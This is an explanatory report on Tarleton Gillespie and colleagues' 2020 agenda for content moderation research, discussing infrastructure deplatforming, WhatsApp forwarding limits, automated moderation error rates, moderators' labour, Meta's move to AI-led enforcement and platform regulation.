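# Tarleton Gillespie's research agendas for content moderation policy

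## The 2020 article and its case for looking beyond the largest platforms

Tarleton Gillespie is a communication scholar who studies how technology companies decide what people may say and see online. According to his Microsoft Research staff profile, he works at the company's New England laboratory in a team of sociologists, anthropologists and media scholars, and is an affiliated professor at Cornell University. His 2018 book *Custodians of the Internet* examined how social media companies' content guidelines determine which posts are appropriate, and what this private governance means for freedom of expression. Since 2020 he has also published, alone or with others, shorter pieces on what researchers in the field ought to study: a 2020 article on content moderation, a 2023 commentary on researchers' independence from industry, and an essay on adversarial testing of AI systems, first posted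 in December 2024.

*Expanding the debate about content moderation* (Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2020) defines content moderation broadly. The definition covers the detection and assessment of content or behaviour that "platforms or other information intermediaries" deem unacceptable, and whatever those companies then do about it. It also includes the rules, workers and technology involved, and the procedures for enforcement and appeal. A platform, in this literature, is an online service that hosts and organises what its users post or exchange. "Other information intermediaries" include app stores, web hosts and payment firms, which most people would not think of as moderators. The paper calls moderation "socio-technical", meaning that it consists of people, institutions and rules as well as software, and that nobody can understand one part without the others.

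### How the article came about

The article began as roundtable sessions at the October 2019 conference of the Association of Internet Researchers in Brisbane, whose theme was trust in the system. Nicolas Suzor, a scholar of platform governance, also spoke there, but contractual conflicts kept him out of the written version. *Internet Policy Review* received the manuscript from Gillespie and colleagues on 19 May 2020 and published it on 21 October, in a special issue of six papers from the conference. The issue's editors, Mezei and Verteș-Olteanu (2020), call it a "roundtable essay" in *From trust in the system to trust in the content*. Nine scholars each sign a short contribution, and Gillespie and Patricia Aufderheide, of American University, add a joint introduction and conclusion. The nine do not share a single position, so each claim in the article is attributable only to whoever signed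 it.

The article has three parts. In the first, Gillespie, Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández and Ysabel Gerrard look at services and practices other than Facebook's. The second concerns the health of open societies. Aram Sinnreich and Elinor Carmi write about algorithms and the filtering of "deviant" users, and Sarah Myers West writes about what people lose when a company suspends them. In the third, Robert Gorwa, Sarah T. Roberts and Aufderheide discuss government regulation. All of the contributors draw on earlier work, including their own, to propose questions, and none reports a new study.

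### From scandal to statute

Gillespie and Aufderheide observe in their introduction that research tends to follow scandals. The 2016 US election made misinformation the main concern, the Christchurch shooting shifted attention to hate and domestic terrorism, and Covid-19 brought it back to misinformation. Scholars also tend to study a single large platform, where problems are apparent, data are plentiful and research subjects already have accounts. Lawmakers focus on large platforms too. When the US Congress began its inquiries, it called Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg first, and senior people from Google, Twitter and YouTube soon after.

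These habits become a problem when they turn into law. A legislature may write a rule with Facebook in mind, but the rule will probably bind every service that carries users' content. Facebook can hire the staff and lawyers needed to comply, while a small forum may not be able to. A law meant to restrain the largest companies could therefore strengthen them against their competitors.

The early steps of the argument are easy to accept, but the last, that regulation could favour incumbents, is less secure. Gillespie and Aufderheide say only that this "could" happen. They support it by pointing to similar worries about privacy and copyright law, and they offer no figures for moderation. Whether it happens also depends on how the law is drafted, since a legislature can exempt small services or ask less of them, as the European Union later did when it graded duties by size. Gillespie and Aufderheide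 ask for obligations that fit a service's scale, purpose and design, so their argument is best read as a reasonable warning to legislators, not as proof that regulation must favour incumbents.

### Moderation everywhere

Gillespie's own contribution, "Moderation everywhere", describes the range of places this wider inquiry would cover. They include comment threads, multiplayer games, dating sites, app stores and gig-economy marketplaces, which differ in language, technical design, business model and purpose. Their moderation decisions are more connected than they appear. Policy staff move between companies, Instagram and Facebook share resources, and smaller platforms hire the same few outside vendors, so the same workers and software may enforce rules on many sites. Several large companies also oversee GIFCT, a shared database of terrorist propaganda. Once one member identifies an item as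 terrorist propaganda, the others can act on it, even where their own criteria differ. Gillespie calls such arrangements "content cartels", a term he borrows from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

Moderation on one platform can also affect others. In the same special issue, Simon Copland examined Reddit's "quarantine" of two forums, a measure that hides a forum from search and the front page without deleting it. According to Mezei and Verteș-Olteanu's summary of his results, hateful activity on Reddit fell, but the content and its creators moved to less restrictive sites. Measuring only Reddit would therefore have made the quarantine look like a success.

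Gillespie imagines a political provocateur who posts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook, takes payments through PayPal and donations through Patreon, sells T-shirts on Threadless, sends a Mailchimp newsletter, organises events with EventBrite and earns advertising money from Google. Any of these companies may decide that the provocateur has broken its standards. Losing only the T-shirt shop would not silence the provocateur, but losing every service at once "does begin to approach something like censorship", in Gillespie's words. A researcher who studies each company's decision separately will miss this combined effect.

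Moderation also happens in what Gillespie calls the infrastructural stack, the layers of services on which a site depends. His first case is Cloudflare, which dropped the Daily Stormer, a white nationalist website, in August 2017. Gillespie writes that the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was no longer willing to host the site, but Cloudflare was not its host. Prince explained in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the company had relayed the site's traffic, which speeds up loading and absorbs attacks, and had answered the look-ups that connect a domain name to a server. He had long argued that cutting off such a customer leaves the content online, only slower to load and easier to attack. By 2017 he doubted that the distinction between slowing a site and removing it still mattered much, because attacks had grown so large that they would take an unpopular site offline if it had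 no protection. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to stop protecting the Daily Stormer so that they could do this. If anything, the correction helps Gillespie's case, because it shows that a company that stored none of the site's pages could still decide whether anyone read them.

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out the computers that whole platforms run on. Gillespie notes that they usually claim to be neutral, though their contracts let them drop a client for many reasons. His example is Microsoft's treatment of Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Gillespie, who works for Microsoft, writes that the company apologised for confusion over an alleged threat to ban Gab and later urged it to leave. Microsoft's statement in BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why Microsoft Threatened To Ban Gab Over Hate Speech* (August 2018) was firmer than his account suggests.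 The company had concluded that certain posts incited violence against Jews, and it warned that it might suspend Gab if the network did not remove them or respond within 48 hours. Gab's founder said the network had deleted two posts, according to Axios' *Microsoft could suspend cloud hosting for Gab* (2018). Microsoft still ended the agreement in September.

The next month a gunman attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh, and a man with the suspect's name had posted on Gab that morning. Apple and Google had already kept Gab out of their app stores. The Associated Press (2018) reported that after the attack, the domain registrar GoDaddy gave Gab 24 hours to leave, and PayPal and Stripe stopped handling its payments. Gab went offline briefly. A week after GoDaddy's notice, Fortune (2018) reported that another registrar had accepted the domain.

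Gillespie sees two opposing dangers here. One is that if many companies align their decisions, because they see problems the same way or because acting together gives them political cover, the whole information environment may drift towards one outlook and leave banned speakers with nowhere to go. Gab was nearly in that position for a few days. That does not mean the companies conspired. PayPal said it had been cancelling Gab's account before the shooting, and a massacre is reason enough for several firms to reach the same conclusion in one weekend.

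The other danger is that every company sets its own shifting and opaque rules, so people with contentious things to say cannot tell what will get them removed. Cloudflare is the better example. Prince called his decision to drop the Daily Stormer "arbitrary" in an internal email (Fortune, 2017). In January 2018 he said that the company would err towards neutrality and not do the same again (Fortune, 2018). But two years after the Daily Stormer decision, Cloudflare dropped another customer, the message board 8chan, according to the company post summarised in the University of Notre Dame's *Terminating Service for 8Chan*.

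Gillespie does not say how policy could reduce one danger without increasing the other. Common standards would make decisions more predictable but also more uniform. Prince's post contains part of an answer in its appeal to due process, which would require that people be able to know a system's rules and that decisions be public. Each company could meet that demand while keeping rules very different from those of other companies. However, this would not help a speaker whom all the companies happen to exclude under their different rules.

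### Moderating messages that nobody else can read

Matamoros-Fernández, of Queensland University of Technology, discusses WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. The company still moderates by using machine learning to spot abusive accounts, disabling more than two million of them a month, and scanning unencrypted content such as profile pictures. It also slows the spread of messages without reading them. Most groups are small circles of family, friends or neighbours, but some in Brazil, Malaysia and India work more like public forums, and users could once forward a message to any number of groups. After mob violence in India and complaints about disinformation, WhatsApp lowered the limit on forwarding a message from twenty chats to five.

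She dates that cut to 2018. But according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), the company began testing a limit of five in India in July 2018 and did not extend it to all users until January 2019. In April 2020 it limited much-forwarded messages to one chat at a time. When WhatsApp announced this change, it said its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide.

Matamoros-Fernández objects that no outsider could check the 25% figure, because only WhatsApp can see how people behave on the app. The announcement gives neither a baseline nor a method. The figure also counts all forwards, including prayers and jokes, so even if it is correct, it does not measure the change in forwards of harmful material.

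Outside researchers had tried another method a year earlier. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) used open invitation links to join about 6,500 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and tracked copies of the same image from one group to another. They then simulated the spread of a message the way epidemiologists simulate infection. Everyone in a group that receives the message counts as exposed. Each exposed person has some chance of forwarding it to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups, whose members then become exposed too. Lower limits slowed the spread at least tenfold, but a message that people were eager enough to share still reached the whole network quickly. The simulation covers only public groups and shows what a limit should do under the model's assumptions, so it cannot confirm WhatsApp's account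 of what happened.

Since 2020, researchers have also asked users to donate their messages. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp (2024)* relies on small samples of 31 to 75 people. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp (2025)* uses data that 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated from 5,953 groups, including 74,037 messages that had been forwarded five or more times. Researchers can therefore now see some viral traffic that only the company could see before. But the donations date from years after the forwarding limits, so no one can use them to compare traffic before and after the limits, which is the comparison needed to support the 25% claim.

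Governments have wanted more direct access to encrypted services. A 2018 Australian law requires companies to give police and intelligence agencies technical help in accessing suspects' encrypted conversations. Matamoros-Fernández warns that breaking encryption would expose activists who use WhatsApp to escape state surveillance. She mentions one alternative, software that checks content on the user's device, but leaves its development to platforms, governments and civil society.

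### Companies that grow faster than their moderation

Gerrard, a sociologist at the University of Sheffield, focuses on apps she calls "popular-by-surprise". Fling, which launched in 2014, invited people to send photos and videos to strangers around the world. It was an instant hit, but pornographic images meant to harass women soon overran it. Apple, with no regulator involved, decided that Fling had become unsafe and removed it from the App Store, which sits well down Gillespie's stack. Fling had a full-time team working on the problem, and its staff tried day and night to build a version that would meet Apple's guidelines, but the company never recovered.

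Gerrard sees a case for holding such companies to looser legal requirements than YouTube, and a case for stricter ones. Germany's Network Enforcement Act required platforms to delete obviously unlawful content within 24 hours, which they can do only if someone is on duty. The British government was then proposing fines for failing a duty of care, and these would probably put some start-ups out of business. But an app without rules or staff can do real harm to its users, and a minimum standard might have kept Fling from launching in the state it did. Gerrard does not choose between the two positions, but suggests that governments support start-ups that outgrow their moderation teams, or provide the expertise that founders tend to acquire too late.

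Fling is weak evidence, as Gerrard partly admits when she notes that it had problems besides moderation. Starting from failures also leaves out any start-ups that grew just as fast and coped. Her question still matters, because any rule based on size is awkward for a company that succeeds suddenly, which can have the audience of a large platform and the staff of a small one. A threshold based on users would cover the company when it is least able to comply, and one based on employees or revenue would exempt it while it is doing the most damage.

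### What suspended users lose

West, then at the AI Now Institute, broadens the subject to include losses that have little to do with speech. These stood out in her research with people whose accounts companies had suspended for breaking community guidelines. Some had no other regular means of contact with distant relatives. Disabled users feared that if their health got worse, nobody in their network would know. Artists regained their Instagram accounts but found that they had lost their followers, and with them their main way of selling work. Alternative news outlets could not function while their administrators served automatic 30-day bans. Others lost access to unrelated services where they had signed in with a Facebook or Google account.

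West concludes that platforms are more like a "web of private infrastructures" than separate venues for speech, in that a penalty at one point spreads to others. Gillespie's provocateur faces the same problem, but West shows it affecting people with no political message. Her contribution does not indicate how common each kind of loss was, so it cannot show that these harms outweigh harms to expression, but it does show that a count of wrongly removed posts would miss these harms.

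### The continuing weight of the largest platforms

Gillespie and Aufderheide criticise the focus on the largest platforms but concede that there are good reasons for it. The largest platforms' policies affect billions of people, bad-faith actors seek out these platforms for their reach, and other services copy their methods. Some of the article's best material also comes from the same few companies. Facebook had owned WhatsApp since 2014, and the app had 1.5 billion monthly users by July 2018, according to Fortune (2018). The people in West's research who lost touch with their families had lost their Facebook accounts.

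A researcher who wants to find the errors that hurt the most people can still reasonably start with Facebook. The case for studying more platforms is stronger when the question is how a law will affect everyone it binds, or what happens to a person whom several companies reject in the same week, because a study of Facebook alone cannot answer either question.

It is unclear whether research has in fact broadened. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) is a dataset of 25 moderation actions from 2015 to 2023 that earlier scholars had repeatedly analysed or singled out as relevant. All 25 took place on Reddit or on Voat, a smaller site of the same kind. *The Big Ban Theory* acknowledges that the existing literature and the availability of data constrained this selection. Scholars can therefore look beyond Facebook and still study only platforms where data are easy to get, which was half of the original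 complaint. There is usually no public record when a cloud provider quietly asks a client to move elsewhere, so the decisions that Gillespie thought hardest to see are likely to remain the least studied.

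## Research questions on automated moderation and the people who moderate

Executives dealt with Gab and the Daily Stormer individually, but large platforms have too many ordinary posts to handle that way. Companies therefore use software to find posts that break their rules and sometimes to remove them. Automated moderation ranges from programs that match uploads against known files to language models that evaluate a post's text. The subject became more pressing while the nine contributors were writing. In March 2020, when Covid-19 kept its American moderators at home, Facebook chose to use software to police some pornography, terrorism and hate speech.

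### Sinnreich's case against automation

Aram Sinnreich, of American University, cites that decision as an example in "Democracy cannot survive algorithmic content moderation", his contribution to the article by Gillespie and colleagues. He grants that software makes mistakes, such as labelling an educational video about breastfeeding as pornography, but he worries more about what happens to a society that hands judgments about speech to machines. He describes three ways this could damage democracy.

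Sinnreich calls one of them the "quantisation of culture", meaning that software reduces a judgment about context to a computation. Fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent, depends on how and why someone uses the work. Obscenity also calls for judgment. In 1964 the Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart declined to define it and wrote "I know it when I see it". Sinnreich argues that the law left these questions to human judgment on purpose. Software will get some of them wrong, and people may in time come to treat its output as the definition of what is acceptable.

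The comparison is too generous to human moderators, because Stewart was one of nine judges considering a single film. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie 2018), an excerpt from *Custodians of the Internet*, describes moderators who may have only seconds for each complaint, are often rated on speed as well as accuracy, and usually see posts out of context. The complaint has also lost most of its meaning by then, because the reporting form has reduced a user's disgust to a menu category and a time code. Much of the reduction that Sinnreich fears therefore happens before any algorithm is involved. On a large platform, the realistic alternative to software is a hurried worker with a rulebook, and Sinnreich does not compare the two.

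Sinnreich calls another danger "institutional convergence". Democracies give the power to make laws, judge cases and enforce judgments to separate institutions, while a platform does all three itself. He says this is true of platform moderation "however it is performed", so automation cannot be the cause. In his view, automation removes the last "fig leaf" of human oversight. He then argues that consumers who accept automatic oversight of platforms are on the way to accepting autocracy as citizens. This is the contribution's boldest claim, and he offers no evidence for it. A researcher could look for some, for instance by asking whether people who are comfortable with automated moderation are also more tolerant of unchecked government.

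The remaining mechanism is the "expansion of scale". Platforms operate globally while laws are local or national, so a platform's algorithms displace decisions about speech that each country would otherwise make for itself. But human moderators who work from one global rulebook displace them too. Software might even make local rules easier to apply, since a company can load a different policy for each country more cheaply than it can retrain thousands of people. Only the quantisation of culture, then, is mainly an objection to software. The other two are objections to private power over speech, and they would still apply if platforms returned to all-human moderation.

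### Human decisions inside automated systems

Elinor Carmi, then at the University of Liverpool, takes nearly the opposite approach. She calls the idea that these systems are completely automated a myth, and uses the writer Astra Taylor's word for the pretence, "fauxtomation". Somebody has always decided which people and behaviour count as deviant, and the company hides that decision.

Carmi's main example is a set of leaked TikTok guidelines that told moderators to suppress posts by people who looked old, ugly, fat or disabled, and posts filmed in poor areas such as slums. TikTok said it wanted to prevent bullying, but the documents gave a commercial reason, that such posts made new users less likely to stay. Carmi compares this to a noise map of New York that the Bell Telephone Company helped to make from 1929, in which the "noisy" included African-Americans, street sellers with pushcarts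 and union protesters. She argues that in both cases a measuring system was used to present a commercial preference as a fact about who was disturbing others.

Carmi's example is a problem for Sinnreich's argument because people wrote TikTok's rules and helped to apply them, and their involvement protected nobody. Sinnreich would have scholars ask what society loses when it delegates judgment to a machine, while Carmi would have them find out who wrote the instructions and what the company stood to gain.

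In the joint conclusion, Gillespie and Patricia Aufderheide take a third position and call for more software of a different kind. They write that most work on machine learning in moderation focuses on whether a program can spot pornography, harassment or hate faster or more accurately than a person. This focus has crowded out tools to help moderators, community managers and users understand a community's existing norms, or see that a pattern of behaviour is becoming risky. Other tools might show one community how differently another experiences the same material. For example, a volunteer who was unsure about a joke could look up how the forum's regulars had received similar ones before deciding.

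Two years later, Wright (2022) gave the complaint about priorities some support in *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale*, observing that much of the literature still treated moderation as a series of decisions and judged algorithms by their accuracy. The proposal is easier to picture on a forum with its own moderators than on Facebook, where there may be no community whose norms a tool could display. Gillespie and Aufderheide do not discuss who would pay for such tools, and a company that wants to reduce its wage bill has a reason to prefer software that replaces moderators.

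### Size as a reason to automate

Gillespie took up that preference in a companion article, *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020). Companies and others often justify automation by pointing to the size of platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, which makes automation look inevitable. He replies that even if automated moderation worked, "it is not clear that we should" use it.

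The size of platforms is a strong argument for automated moderation. The 2018 excerpt quotes Del Harvey, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, who said that a one-in-a-million event happened 500 times a day on the service. In 2009 Facebook could still assign 150 of its 850 employees to moderation, "one click at a time". Gillespie distinguishes size from scale, by which he means that moderation becomes a different activity as it grows. Members of a forum can argue about a hard case together, but a company with hundreds of identical cases needs a procedure, which is much easier to automate.

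A small error rate also produces many mistakes when it applies to millions of posts. The figures in this example are invented for this report. Suppose users publish 10 million posts and 100,000 of them (1%) break the rules. A program catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the 9.9 million acceptable posts. It then flags 95,000 posts correctly and 99,000 wrongly, so slightly more than half of the posts it flags break no rule.

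Real detectors of the time were worse on this measure. According to Gillespie, the best nudity detector was said to find 94% of nude images and wrongly flag 5% of the others. With the same 10 million items and 1% of violations, it would make 94,000 correct flags and 495,000 wrong ones. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 9,900 wrong flags, fewer than one in ten of all flags.

The harm a wrong flag does depends on what happens next. A flag that sends a post to a human reviewer takes up the reviewer's time, but if flagged posts are deleted, 99,000 people lose something they were entitled to publish. It also matters how the errors are distributed. Gillespie contrasts a program that occasionally mistakes a baby photo for pornography with one that systematically misreads black skin, and the two could have the same error rate.

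### The people who moderate

The 2020 article includes human labour in its definition of moderation, but none of the nine contributions sets out a research programme on moderators' pay, health or employment. Sinnreich leaves the subject to other scholars. Sarah T. Roberts, whose earlier research described commercial content moderation as a job, writes here mainly about American law, though she credits low-paid, easily replaced moderators in Silicon Valley with being among the first to see the wider implications of their work. The article otherwise relies on earlier findings by her and others. The supportive tools in its conclusion would help moderators decide cases but would not change their terms of employment.

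Lindsay Blackwell, a researcher who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, later asked people in the field what was going wrong. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes six online workshops she held in June and July 2022 with 33 participants from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations. In groups of four to seven, they listed the obstacles to moderating at scale and mapped how the process worked. They then redrew the map without practical limits and sorted their proposals by whether they could be achieved in one, five or ten years.

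Participants agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable, and that the companies fall short. They traced much of this to growth targets and labour conditions. Outsourced moderators do very hard work for low pay and without the benefits of regular staff. Jan Smole, who had worked at TikTok and Facebook, said moderators under pressure to meet productivity targets cut corners and make mistakes. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said performance reviews rewarded new features, so colleagues dropped the "grueling" work of dealing with outsourcing sites. Another participant recalled that a hurricane in the Philippines had cut the power and left no reviewers there able to work. Civil society groups reported death threats and compiled lists of harmful terms for the companies without pay.

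These accounts link working conditions to the quality of decisions, which the 2020 agenda could have made central. If a moderator wrongly removes a post because a target allows only a few seconds to review it, a study of the rule or of the user will miss the cause. More money may not be enough, though. Matthew Katsaros, a former Facebook researcher, pointed out that the company had spent billions and employed tens of thousands of people, and he was not sure the problem had got any better.

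Blackwell recruited industry participants through people she already knew, because they could lose their jobs for talking to a researcher. She acknowledges that the most precarious workers are largely missing, so the study is better evidence of how professionals see outsourcing than of what outsourced moderators experience. Roberts and Sarah Myers West both took part, so some of the study's agreement with the 2020 article comes from the same people. The workshops took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter and before companies began using large language models to do moderators' work.

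### Meta's changes since 2025

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has since changed course twice. In January 2025 it announced that it would end third-party fact-checking and greatly reduce automated detection. It would keep searching for illegal and high-severity material but rely more on users' reports for lesser violations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, noted that Meta also promised more staff to review appeals.

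Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content had stayed largely the same in most problem areas. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018, and spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation based in Beirut, argued that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations.

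The arithmetic supports SMEX's reasoning. If the program in the illustration scanned only half of the posts, it would make 49,500 wrong flags instead of 99,000 without being any more accurate, and it would catch half as many violations. Relying on reports can improve the ratio of right flags to wrong ones if users report violations more often than they report acceptable posts. But it leaves up whatever nobody reports, including hateful posts in groups whose members all enjoy them.

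Meta was meanwhile preparing to automate more of its moderation. According to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), the company wrote in May 2025 that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas". Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced in March 2026 that AI would lead enforcement wherever it consistently outperformed the existing systems. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Each day, one new system stopped 5,000 attempted log-in thefts that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

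The result for sexual solicitation is the more informative of the two because the model found more violations while making fewer mistakes. A stricter setting alone could not achieve this, since a program that flags more messages catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. For the same reason, a count of attempts stopped is of little use without a count of innocent messages blocked.

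The change then went faster than outsiders had expected. In March, Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* gave the timetable as "over the next few years". By June, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had replaced half of human review requests, and Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that in Meta's tests the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. An insider objected that the models still removed harmless posts and that such a rapid change had too little oversight.

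In November, employees told the Guardian that the result was "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder to get wrong decisions reversed. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian article, in which one employee describes "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta rejected the criticism and repeated the 13% and 10% figures.

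Both accounts can be true. Decisions can improve by 13% on average while getting worse in one language, and staff who handle complaints see the failures but not the millions of uneventful decisions. The 13% is also relative, so if human reviewers had made the 99,000 wrong flags in the illustration, 13% fewer would still leave about 86,000, with fewer people to hear the appeals. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need error rates for each language and type of violation, and the share of appeals that succeed.

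### What better accuracy would settle

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, July 2026) revisits the position EFF took at the start of the pandemic, when it asked platforms to keep their new automation temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry conclude that automation has become permanent and that many of the safeguards never arrived. EFF accepts that software can spare moderators from horrific material and might become precise enough to reduce wrongful removals, but its first recommendation is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. That sounds like Gillespie and Aufderheide's proposal but is more modest, because EFF's examples, flagging posts and deciding which ones a person should see first, are still forms of detection.

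According to EFF, leaked Meta documents showed that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This could mean that 77% of the deleted posts were nonviolent, or that the algorithms deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. In the first case, the algorithms were bad at detecting rare material, like the detector in the illustration. The second is hardly credible, because most ordinary Arabic conversation would have disappeared from the platform.

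Better models weaken part of the case against automation. In 2018 Gillespie thought software might never overcome its lack of context, users' evasive tactics and the shifting nature of offence. Language models can take in context, slang and coded language that earlier classifiers missed, so a blanket claim that machines cannot read context is no longer a good reason to keep them out of moderation. Sinnreich's argument about fair use and obscenity is weaker for the same reason, at least as a prediction that software will get such cases wrong.

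Some moderation cases have no agreed answer. One of Blackwell's participants said that in one of the biggest datasets, about a third of annotators disagreed even about posts rated "toxic". Joseph Seering, a researcher then at Stanford, concluded that a model's performance can improve only up to a point, because beyond it there is no objective truth to match. Past that point, a model can be "accurate" only in the sense that it agrees with the people the company chose as its standard. Meta compares its systems with its most experienced reviewers and, according to The Decoder, trains those systems on reviewers' past decisions.

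Carmi's objection therefore grows stronger as the models improve. If TikTok had given its leaked guidelines to an excellent language model, the model would have hidden disabled people more thoroughly than any hurried moderator could, and it would have been highly accurate by TikTok's own measure. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) made the general point before language models arrived that even a "well optimized" system can make moderation harder to audit, complicate questions of fairness and hide that decisions about speech are political. Accuracy also doesn't answer people who object to any company or government checking speech before publication, a point Llansó (2020) makes in the title *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*.

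Accurate software can spare moderators material that nobody should have to watch all day. But people have to label the examples it learns from, and EFF notes that they face much the same exposure and low pay as moderators. Gillespie and his co-authors later raised this concern about the people who red-team AI systems. Many of the workers who helped to train the models now look likely to lose their jobs, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). The work may also get harder for those who stay. A data science manager at Twitter told Blackwell that the most difficult cases go to people because algorithms cannot settle them, so moderators could end up spending nearly all their time on such cases. To find out whether this is happening, researchers will have to interview the remaining moderators soon and find the dismissed ones before they scatter.

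## Research questions on regulation, transparency and access to data

Companies hold most of the records that would settle the arguments about automation. Governments can make companies disclose some of these records and can also press companies to change what they remove. The last three contributions to the article by Gillespie and colleagues are about government, and the joint conclusion adds proposals for legislators. A European law now does much of what they proposed, so its results are a partial test of their proposals.

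### How governments get companies to change their rules

Robert Gorwa, then at the University of Oxford, argued that scholars had learned much about how moderation works but little about the politics around it. He described that politics as a "platform governance triangle", an idea from his earlier work. One corner is companies and their industry associations, and another is regulators, policymakers and political institutions. The third is civil society, in which he included campaign groups, journalists, researchers and individuals. On this view, a rule that a company announces as its own may result from bargaining among all three.

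Most of Gorwa's questions are about who gets their way. He asks how pressure from policymakers affects a company's content rules, and whether the rules then change in one region or everywhere. When a government succeeds, he asks whether that is because companies need its market, its regulators are capable, or consumers support it. He also asks how platforms lobby, which civil society strategies best protect users' rights, and what countries in the Global South can do about processes that the US and the EU dominate. The answers depend on domestic politics, contacts between policymakers in different countries, and international institutions. Scholars of communication rarely have training in these subjects, so Gorwa wants political scientists and specialists in regulation and public policy to join them.

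He offers no answers, but later events provide some cases. In November 2026 Meta accepted binding commitments to the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that people in the EU will be able to reach the tools for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and to explain an appeal in writing and attach files. These changes are regional, and the regulator that won them has a large market and the power to fine. Britain may be a contrasting case. As part of a legal settlement, Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and other protections for American teenagers. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that the British government expects similar protections for UK users. If Meta extends them without a legal order, that would suggest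 that the government of a smaller market can sometimes win changes by asking.

### Section 230 as an American export

Sarah T. Roberts, of the University of California, Los Angeles, writes about Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post and lets them moderate without losing that protection. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be sued for it, but someone libelled on Facebook normally has to sue the author of the post. The company may remove the post or leave it up, and Roberts is interested in this discretion. She calls moderation under Section 230 a tool of "soft power", because American companies take their own country's norms, and a legal arrangement that suits them, to the rest of the world.

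Roberts's evidence comes from trade agreements. At a congressional hearing in 2019, Google's lawyer Katherine Oyama told legislators that Google and other companies were adding clauses like Section 230 to such agreements. Roberts saw this as a way of spreading the law abroad just when Congress was beginning to question it. A treaty clause would also make the law harder to repeal, since repeal might put the United States in breach of the agreement.

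The testimony is good evidence of what the companies wanted, but not that any clause changed the law or the moderation of posts in a partner country. Roberts's description of these agreements as "typically secret" fits the negotiations, but the finished texts are public. One such clause, Article 19.17 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, has been in force since July 2020, so legal scholars could examine whether Mexican and Canadian courts have since become less willing to hold platforms liable.

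Roberts thought the existing arrangement was unlikely to survive "the next few years", but Section 230 was still in force at the end of 2025. Its spread abroad has met more resistance, since the EU also shields platforms from liability for users' posts but attaches far more conditions.

### Whether regulation was about to turn

Patricia Aufderheide looks to history for what might come next. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi described how market principles came to govern English life with the state's help, and how society then pushed back. Aufderheide uses his term "double movement" for this reaction, which brought workers' rights, pollution controls and public health measures. She stresses that it arose from scandals, disasters and social movements with no common ideology, which created pressure that politicians could not ignore, and not from the plan of a far-sighted government.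 Businesses fought every measure and the results fell short, but people came to expect more of companies and government.

She says only that platforms were "perhaps" approaching such a moment. The idea is hard to test because a new law would count as part of the movement, and its repeal could count as the resistance such movements always meet. A stricter test would be whether the new duties impose a real burden on companies, outlast the scandal that produced them, and survive a change of government. Rules that companies can satisfy with paperwork would be evidence against the idea.

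Europe has since moved in the direction she hoped for, but the United States has not. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to end "censorship". The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that the order recast the previous administration's work against misinformation as pressure on platforms to suppress speech. This is also a reaction against the power of platforms, backed by public anger, but its supporters want less moderation. Polanyi's history explains why a reaction might come, but not which of these demands would succeed.

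### What the joint conclusion asks of legislators

Gillespie and Aufderheide call the transparency reports of the time, in which companies publish figures on their own moderation, an "impoverished first step". They accept that companies have one good reason for secrecy, since people who want to evade the rules can learn from whatever a company discloses. But they still want some transparency to be compulsory for all platforms, so that no company is disadvantaged by being open.

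For more sensitive material, they suggest protected sharing with "certain categories of researchers". Their model is the university ethics board, which reviews a study in advance to protect the people in it. They cite cybersecurity research as evidence that such arrangements can work. They also want duties to vary with a service's scale, purpose and design.

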